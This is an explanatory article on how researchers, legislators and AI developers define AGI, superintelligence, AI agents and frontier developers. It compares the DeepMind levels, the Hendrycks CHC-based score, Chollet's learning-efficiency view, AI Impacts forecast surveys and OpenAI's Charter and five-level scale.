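# How AI developers define superintelligence and general-purpose AI agents

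## What a definition of advanced AI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all such tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are building one or the other, and legislators have begun to use the same terms. Neither term has an agreed meaning beyond these rough definitions. Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because each has made the rough definition precise in a different way.

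### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a trained neural network, which is a very large web of simple calculations. To train the network, a company feeds it text, images and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of numerical parameters until the outputs are good. An AI system is the model plus the software around it. That software includes at least an interface for inputs and outputs, and usually also standing instructions, filters, and connections to outside programs such as a search engine. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models.

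Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, proposed roughly this division after reviewing academic papers, laws and technical standards. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which defined a model only as part of a system. Courts have already had to distinguish models from systems. In a Chinese case over an application named AlienChat, the court found the developers guilty of producing obscene material because the parts they had built around the model had led it to generate that material.

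An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. A system that searches for flights, compares them and books one is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about flights barely qualifies. Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human instruction or approval, is separate from capability. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) points out that people might build an AGI and still decide not to let it work unsupervised.

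A frontier developer, in ordinary use, is a company that trains the most capable general models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In 2025, California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defined the term by the amount of computation used in training. Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The two definitions may therefore cover different companies.

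### The choices

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A full definition has to specify somewhat more: the range of tasks, the comparison group, the margin of superiority, the time and money allowed, what counts as one system, whether the definition covers acting in the world, and how to test whether a system qualifies.

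A definition can cover a single field, such as chess, the mental work that people ordinarily do, or every task that a computer could in principle pose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence uses the widest of these ranges. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that range as infeasible. Definitions in the middle tend to require "most" tasks without specifying the share. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and still below 100, since individual people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

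"Most" also leaves open how to combine abilities. AI systems tend to be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, and an average lets the strengths offset the weaknesses. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead divide cognition into ten faculties, place the system within the range of human scores on each, and treat a result below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that without an agreed set of tasks and an agreed way of combining abilities, "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison" and cannot support a theory.

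Definitions vary just as widely in whom they compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only people who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults. Forecasters use both the typical worker and the domain expert, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Definitions of superintelligence can set a higher standard, as in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI with large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

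Genewein and colleagues also note that people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues allow the human experts only the technology of 2010.

A definition also has to set the margin, which is how well the AI must perform relative to its comparison group. It may require the AI to match the group, beat it, or far exceed it. Morris and colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults (the 50th, 90th, and 99th, then everyone), but a percentile cannot express how far ahead of everyone a system is. Defining "far exceeds" requires another unit, such as the number of experts needed to equal the system or the time they would take.

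Many definitions omit time and cost. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based on breadth of tasks because they "count outputs without counting costs". Burnell and colleagues give the example of two systems that fix a programming bug, one in a minute and the other in six hours. Both succeed, but few people would find them equally useful. If a definition does include a cost limit, such as "at no more than the cost of a human worker", a system can fail it now and pass it later without changing, because computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years.

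A definition has to settle what counts as one system, which is harder for software than for people because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and the copies can divide up a job. Genewein and colleagues accept that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, and they make the group of human opponents correspondingly large. A definition also has to settle how much of the surrounding software to include. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because users never use the model without them. They concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

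A definition of advanced AI has to settle whether the system must be able to act in the physical world. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, reports the same position. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects that any definition leaving out walking and handling things is not general at all. Even for desk work, a definition has to settle whether the system must take actions or only give advice, and whether it must actually be in use or only be capable of the work. Morris and colleagues require only the capability, because laws or social resistance could keep a capable system from being used.

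Finally, a definition has to settle how systems will be tested. Burnell and colleagues ask for outside auditors, tasks that the developer has kept out of the training data, and human volunteers who work under the same conditions and with the same tools as the system. Tools can still spoil a test. If a system may search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Morris and colleagues add that it is much easier to show that a system is not an AGI than to show that it is. To rule a system out, a tester needs only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but no finite set of tasks covers everything a general intelligence could do.

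### A mathematician that cannot keep a shop

Suppose a system proves theorems better than any living mathematician but cannot run a small shop. Within a month it orders too much stock, gives away discounts and loses money.

Both halves of the example have some basis in fact. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent AI results, a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time. The model that ran an office shop in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Willison (2026) relays an account from Andon Labs, the company running a similar experiment in Stockholm, of an AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Agents have improved since the office shop, so the hopeless shopkeeper is a supposition. By June 2026 Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs was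 telling Fortune (2026) that agents were running whole businesses with no human decision-maker, and that humans could probably not do much better.

The starting definition covers two tasks, mathematics and shopkeeping. A system is human-level if it matches people who do each job for a living, and superhuman if it beats all of them at both. It gets the same hours and budget as they do. One copy of the model does the work. The shop test is a month of trading, in which the model places its own orders and sets its own prices. The system falls short of human level by this definition. The table changes one setting at a time and keeps the rest the same.

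| Choice | New setting | What the same system then does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task range | Mathematics only | Beats every human at the one task that counts | Superhuman |
| Task range | Both tasks, averaged | Makes up in theorems what it loses in the shop | Human-level |
| Comparison group | Adults picked at random | Loses about as much in the shop as they would | Human-level |
| Time and cost | A day of computing over each order | Catches its mistakes before the order goes out | Human-level |
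| One system | A hundred copies, some checking the others | Turns a small profit | Human-level |
| Acting in the world | Advice only, with a human owner placing orders | Writes a sound business plan | Human-level |
| Test | One day of trading | Closes in profit, before its mistakes add up | Human-level |

The table has no row for the margin by which a system must outperform people, because in the shop the system does worse than they do. The margin matters when mathematics is considered alone. A system slightly better than the best mathematician is superhuman if the definition accepts any lead, but not if it requires a large one. A limit on spending can also keep a system from qualifying. If each proof uses a million dollars of computing and the system may spend no more than a mathematician's salary, mathematicians will prove more theorems than it does.

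Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. An average hides the failure a shop's owner would care about, and one day is too short a trial for a business. Serious proposals still differ on the comparison group. How to treat copies is also unsettled, since the businesses Petersson described already run on a lead agent with several sub-agents. Morris and colleagues would keep the word "superhuman" but specify the field it applies to. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as "Superhuman Narrow AI".

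Aguilera Briones similarly tested the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It remained undecided under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so others need to check the individual verdicts. The disagreement between the definitions is much less in doubt, because they measure different things.

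### Where the wording has consequences

Researchers can often use terms loosely. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" and "ASI" informally, reasoning that intelligence is a continuum and that their argument needs only a clear gap between the two. Contracts and statutes need more precision, because somebody has to decide whether a right or a duty has come into force. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft has tied some of the companies' rights to the arrival of AGI. Developers' safety policies require extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of some dangerous ability. In California, a company that meets the legal definition of a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The legislature apparently expected its definitions to become outdated,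 since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to them every year.

"Superintelligence" now has the same problem, more severely. As Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), a presidential order of September 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and defined it as everything that federal law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals set by people, which would cover a spam filter. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover spam filters under the order's definition, but might not apply to any existing system under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use.

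## Human-level AI in the research literature

Researchers proposed ways to recognise human-level AI long before legislators took an interest. The best known is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 as an "imitation game". A person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a human or a machine. The machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human.

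Researchers have largely dropped the Turing test as a definition because its outcome depends on the judges, and people are easy to fool. Morris and colleagues note that language models could pass some versions of it by 2023, when they were still weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that the test avoids defining intelligence and leaves the question to judges who have no definition either. Turing himself meant the test mainly as a device in a philosophical argument.

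Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can do almost any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book, whose definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Self-understanding and brain-like complexity are hard to test for, and most later definitions are based only on what a system can do.

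### Levels of AGI

Morris and Legg were among the Google DeepMind researchers who tried in 2023 to bring the competing definitions into one scheme, which they presented the following year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it. The system need not be conscious or think as people do.
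2. It should cover both generality, meaning the breadth of tasks a system can do, and performance, meaning how well it does them. A chatbot that attempts everything and is often wrong has generality without performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill is optional.
4. It should require only that the system could do the work, not that anyone has put it to work.
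5. The tests should resemble tasks that people value outside the laboratory, even if a computer cannot easily score them.
6. It should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The result is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in two columns, "narrow" and "general". Level 0, below the five performance levels, is for ordinary software. Autonomy has a separate scale. The examples date from 2023.

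| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
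| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None; this cell is labelled "artificial superintelligence" |

Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the minimum it achieves on most tasks, so strong results on a few tasks do not raise that level. In September 2023, the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level on most other tasks. The researchers therefore classed these models as Emerging AGI.

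The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, which makes "Competent" a much higher standard than it sounds. If only fifty of a thousand adults know Portuguese, the median adult in the whole group cannot translate it at all, and a crude dictionary program would do better. A Competent system has to match the median of the fifty who know the language. A Competent AGI has to meet the same standard in most cognitive tasks, including programming and accounting. If the list of tasks covers many professions, no human would qualify.

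In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends comparing AI with skilled people because employers do not hire at random. Writing in early 2026, Todd judged that AI was superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours. It was still worse than almost everyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, or at learning from experience over longer periods. By that assessment, the models of the time were not yet Competent AGI, even though they excelled at some tasks.

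A comparison with skilled people can easily slip into a comparison with people in general. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and it might have rated lower against professional illustrators. They do say that their ratings of example systems are approximate.

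The grid is most useful for showing how far apart other definitions are. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGIs because they were general, and generality is what counts. Their AGI is Level 1 on the grid. Legg's own earlier description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Level 2. One sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is at least Level 5, the level the grid calls superintelligence. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is decades away may be using definitions from opposite ends of the grid.

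The grid is an incomplete way to settle such disputes, though, because Morris and colleagues supply no list of tasks and no test. They call for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. Aguilera Briones credits them with treating generality explicitly but finds that nobody has set out a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, which leaves both largely to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that "narrow" and "general" are too few categories, and they propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The objection seems right. A system that can do half of all office work is not narrow in the way a chess program is, but it does not perform at the required standard on "most" tasks either.

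### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues went further in October 2025 by listing the tasks. Their standard is a well-educated adult, whose abilities they describe using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Each cluster of related scores counts as one broad ability.

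From these abilities Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains, each worth ten points. A total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
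| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
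| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5 got 7 points for reasoning: 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 out of 2 for working out what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Adding the ten domain scores gives 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

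Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of choice. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, so planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as telling which of two musical notes is higher. Other weights would give quite different totals. If long-term memory storage counted for half the score and the other nine domains split the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 32.

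The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions include one on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and another on the role of the Guardian Council in Iran. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably score lower.

A more serious problem is that a total score can hide a complete failure in one domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90, yet it would be unable to remember the next day what a colleague had explained to it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

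Averages are less misleading when psychologists test people, because human abilities are correlated. Someone with an excellent vocabulary usually has a reasonable memory too, so a high average is fair evidence that no ability is missing. AI systems' abilities are not correlated in this way. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

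Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but replaces the ordinary average with a family of stricter ones. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, the average with exponent p is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the more the weakest domain pulls down the result. A system with 100 per cent in nine domains and 1 per cent in the tenth has an ordinary average of about 90, a geometric mean of 63 and a harmonic mean of 9. A system with 90 per cent in every domain gets 90 by all three.

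Fourati reports that GPT-5 has an ordinary average of 58 (from the first version of the Hendrycks scores), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 an overall score of 24, compared with 7 for GPT-4.

These stricter figures depend partly on how the calculation handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's score of 16 depends on the size of that number and would have doubled if the number were a thousand times larger. Fourati also points out that the overall scores are close to the two models' results on certain difficult reasoning tests, but one match per model is weak evidence. The general argument does not depend on the exact figures. If a job needs all ten abilities, an average that lets a high score in mathematics offset a low one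 in memory will overrate the system.

It is harder to say whether GPT-5's zero for memory was fair. Developers can compensate for poor memory by giving a model a very long input, such as an entire codebase, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without fixing it, since long inputs are expensive and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues, who would test a system together with its built-in tools, might give the same product a better mark for memory. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better on memory in particular, but still doubted that it would reach the human level in every domain. Todd also doubted that a score of 100 would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

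In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a model against it, but graders may disagree about what counts as a pass. The score of 57 is for a model from 2025 and is a poor guide to how its successors would score.

### Profiles without a total

In a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting where a system ranks among human test-takers on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and impulse control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

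The list overlaps only partly with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, even though both groups started from research on human cognition. The earlier scheme has no separate domains for attention and metacognition. It does include speed, on which GPT-5 scored three out of ten points. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, so a slow but otherwise capable system would look better in their scheme.

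Under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half the human sample on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further evidence before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

Morris and Legg also co-wrote this paper, but it compares AI systems with adults who have a secondary education, whereas the earlier paper compared them with people who have the relevant skill. Most adults in the newer sample cannot program, so a system could beat 90 per cent of them at a programming task and still be worse than nearly every professional programmer. The newer approach is better suited to general faculties such as attention, which everybody has to some degree, than to professional skills.

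So far the framework is only a plan for measurement, and Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems. They consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are public, so their answers may have been in a model's training data. When they announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also opened a competition to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It is also unclear how much a low score on one faculty would matter in practice. For example, they expect a system that plans badly to fail at long tasks, but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links.

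### Intelligence as efficient learning

All of these schemes measure what a system can do at the time of the test, which Chollet thinks is the wrong thing to measure. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 published definitions of intelligence into one, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet sees two ideas in that phrase, skill at particular tasks and the capacity to deal with new ones, and argues that only the second is intelligence.

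Developers can, in Chollet's word, "buy" skill by giving a system enough practice data or programming in enough knowledge. The system can then become arbitrarily good at a task without being able to do anything else. Chess misled people about this because a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The same inference doesn't hold for a chess program. In Chollet's view, the intelligence it displayed belonged largely to the researchers who built it.

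Intelligence, then, is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given three things:

- priors, meaning what the system knew at the start
- experience, meaning how much practice it had
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the test differs from the practice

To make this precise, Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. The learner responds to a series of practice situations, receives feedback and updates itself. At the end it produces a finished "skill program", which is tested on new situations without the learner's help. The program's score shows its skill. The learner's intelligence depends on how good a program it could produce from limited knowledge and practice. For a game-playing neural network, the learner is the training procedure and the skill program is the trained network.

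Chollet's definition can reverse a ranking based on performance. Suppose two systems take up an unfamiliar card game with the same starting knowledge. One wins 90 per cent of its matches after ten million practice games, and the other wins 70 per cent after a hundred. The first performs better, and Morris and colleagues' grid would place it at least as high. By Chollet's definition, the second is very probably more intelligent, because it achieved most of the first system's success with a tiny fraction of the practice. The comparison would be unfair if someone had given the second system a strategy manual beforehand.

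Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its model saw in training, so the model's experience is hard to measure. Chollet therefore designed puzzles for which prior study should be of little use. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, assumes only the basic knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants: an understanding that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose, and simple notions of number and geometry. It requires no language or factual knowledge. Results can differ sharply from those of other tests. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of the strongest models of spring 2026 scored below 0.5% on a later test in the series. Newer models have done far better.

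Other researchers have also treated adaptation as central to intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Even the performance-based schemes include learning. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points to retaining new information.

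Skill is still the right measure for many practical purposes. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know how often the software is right, and has little reason to care how many X-rays it was trained on. Chollet accepts measuring skill when the task is fixed and performing it is the only goal. Learning efficiency matters when a system must handle situations its developers did not foresee, which is a large part of what people usually mean by "general".

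### How wording moves forecasts

The choice of definition also affects predictions, as surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts show most clearly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked different respondents about two milestones that sound almost the same.

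Survey respondents answered questions about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives once machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" is achieved when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both milestones, respondents were instructed to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

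Each respondent paired three probabilities with three dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reached 50 per cent. The 2016 figure for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
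|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | About 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, these answers make little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Yet the gap appeared in all three surveys. A few eccentric replies cannot explain the 2023 gap, since 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

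The definitions may not be the only reason the answers differed. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured more physical work when they read "occupation", or may have disregarded the instruction about feasibility, but they do not claim to know which explanation is right.

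Another change in the question's format had a large effect, even though the definition stayed the same. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance that it would arrive by certain fixed years, and their answers implied that the chance would reach 50 per cent in 34 years.

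The year 2047 is not a forecast of AGI in most of the senses described above, because doing "every task" better and more cheaply than people is a far stricter condition than matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, and Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. Some of the answers already look wrong. Respondents estimated that AI was 27 years away from solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By 2026 AI had solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, with the blow-up proof that Genewein and colleagues list among recent results.

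## How developers define AGI

Like the AI Impacts surveys, the best-known definition from a frontier developer compares machines with paid workers. AGI, according to OpenAI's Charter, means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* dates the Charter to April 9, 2018.

One of the Charter's promises depends on this definition. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Judging those odds requires knowing what counts as AGI, and each phrase of the definition is open to dispute.

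### The Charter phrase by phrase

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous," whereas Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. A program that prepares flawless tax returns but waits for an accountant to approve every step would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI did not specify how much supervision is too much, but human employees answer to managers, so the definition almost certainly allows some. A workable reading is that the system should need no more checking than a competent person in the same job.

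Read literally, the plural "systems" allows a legal program, a driving program and a bookkeeping program to meet the definition together, though none of them is general. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which also came out at the trial, rules this out by requiring a single system. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract's wording is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

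"Outperform humans" rules out systems that only match people, but it doesn't specify the comparison group or address cost. Suppose a system translates better than the average professional working alone, but worse than the same professional using the system and correcting its mistakes. Whether it outperforms humans depends on whether the humans may use AI. If the system's translations were exactly as good as a person's and cost a hundredth as much, an employer would prefer the system, even though it would not outperform the person on quality. The AI Impacts surveys avoided the ambiguity about cost by specifying "better and more cheaply".

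"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to apply, because whether a system meets it depends on how one counts work. In a hypothetical town, 100 workers all work the same hours. Fifteen are professionals, such as lawyers and engineers, who earn $160,000 a year. Twenty-five are clerks who earn $60,000, and sixty are cooks, builders and carers who earn $40,000. Their wages total $6.3 million a year. An AI system outperforms the professionals and clerks at 90% of their work, measured by either time or pay. It cannot do the other 10%, which involves meeting people face to face, or any of the manual work.

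| Unit of work | Calculation | Share the AI does better |
|---|---|---|
| Whole jobs | It covers no job completely | 0% |
| Hours | 0.9 × 40 of the 100 workers | 36% |
| Wages | 0.9 × $3.9 million of $6.3 million | 56% |

The system does "most" of the work only if work is measured by wages. That is probably the most natural reading of "economically valuable", but it means an hour of a lawyer's work counts as much as four hours of a carer's. A developer could then reach AGI by automating the best-paid occupations while most people's jobs stayed much the same.

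The Charter does not exclude physical work. In the imaginary town, manual workers hold 60 per cent of the jobs but earn only 38 per cent of the wages. Software without robots could therefore qualify there if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs or hours. Unpaid work is another gap in the definition. Looking after one's own children, for example, has economic value by most accounts but earns no wage.

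Automation also changes the value of the work. Suppose the AI's services sell for a tenth of what people used to charge, while the amount of work and everyone else's pay stay the same. The work it took over was worth $3.51 million and now sells for $0.35 million. The work that people still do is worth $2.79 million, so the AI's share of the total value falls from 56 per cent to 11 per cent. The AI is as capable as before, but at the new prices it no longer does most of the valuable work. Customers would have to buy about eight times as much of the AI's work to bring its share back to half.

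A definition could avoid this by fixing the list of work and its prices at a date such as 2018, much as Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to the technology of 2010. But a fixed list goes out of date. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and at that year's prices modern farm machinery would come close to doing "most economically valuable work".

Many people want to know whether AI can do their jobs, and the Charter's definition addresses that question despite these gaps. The definition also requires no theory of intelligence. Morris and colleagues count its focus on performance as a strength, but point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value.

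### From five levels to a "personal AGI"

OpenAI has departed from the Charter's wording. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's company page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A highly intelligent system that gave advice but never acted on its own could fit that description. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which, read literally, would include a chess program. That phrase is a passing summary by lawyers and probably not a deliberate change.

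In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale for measuring progress towards AGI. Bloomberg reported it, and The Decoder listed the five levels:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can also take actions
4. Innovators, which can make new inventions
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation

At the time, OpenAI reportedly believed it was about to reach Level 2. Fortune (2024) asked which level counted as AGI and where superintelligence, which OpenAI had described as more intelligent than all humans together, would fit. The Charter's definition doesn't settle which level is AGI, because a Level 3 agent that outperformed people in most jobs would satisfy it without inventing anything or running a company.

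The levels in OpenAI's scale are different kinds of ability, and a system could acquire them in another order, although the word "level" suggests that each stage includes the ones below it. A system that can prove theorems but cannot run a shop would be an Innovator in mathematics and a poor Agent in business. The scale also does not measure quality, so a clumsy agent and an expert one are both at Level 3. Morris and colleagues rate performance, generality and autonomy separately, while OpenAI's scale combines them. The top level, a system that can do the work of an organisation, is ambiguous because the organisation could be a corner shop or a pharmaceutical company.

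During 2025 OpenAI's leaders began to play down the term AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes a March 2025 post in which OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, but now saw the first AGI as one step in a gradual progression towards more useful systems. The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI "a very sloppy term" and, in August 2025, "not a super useful term".

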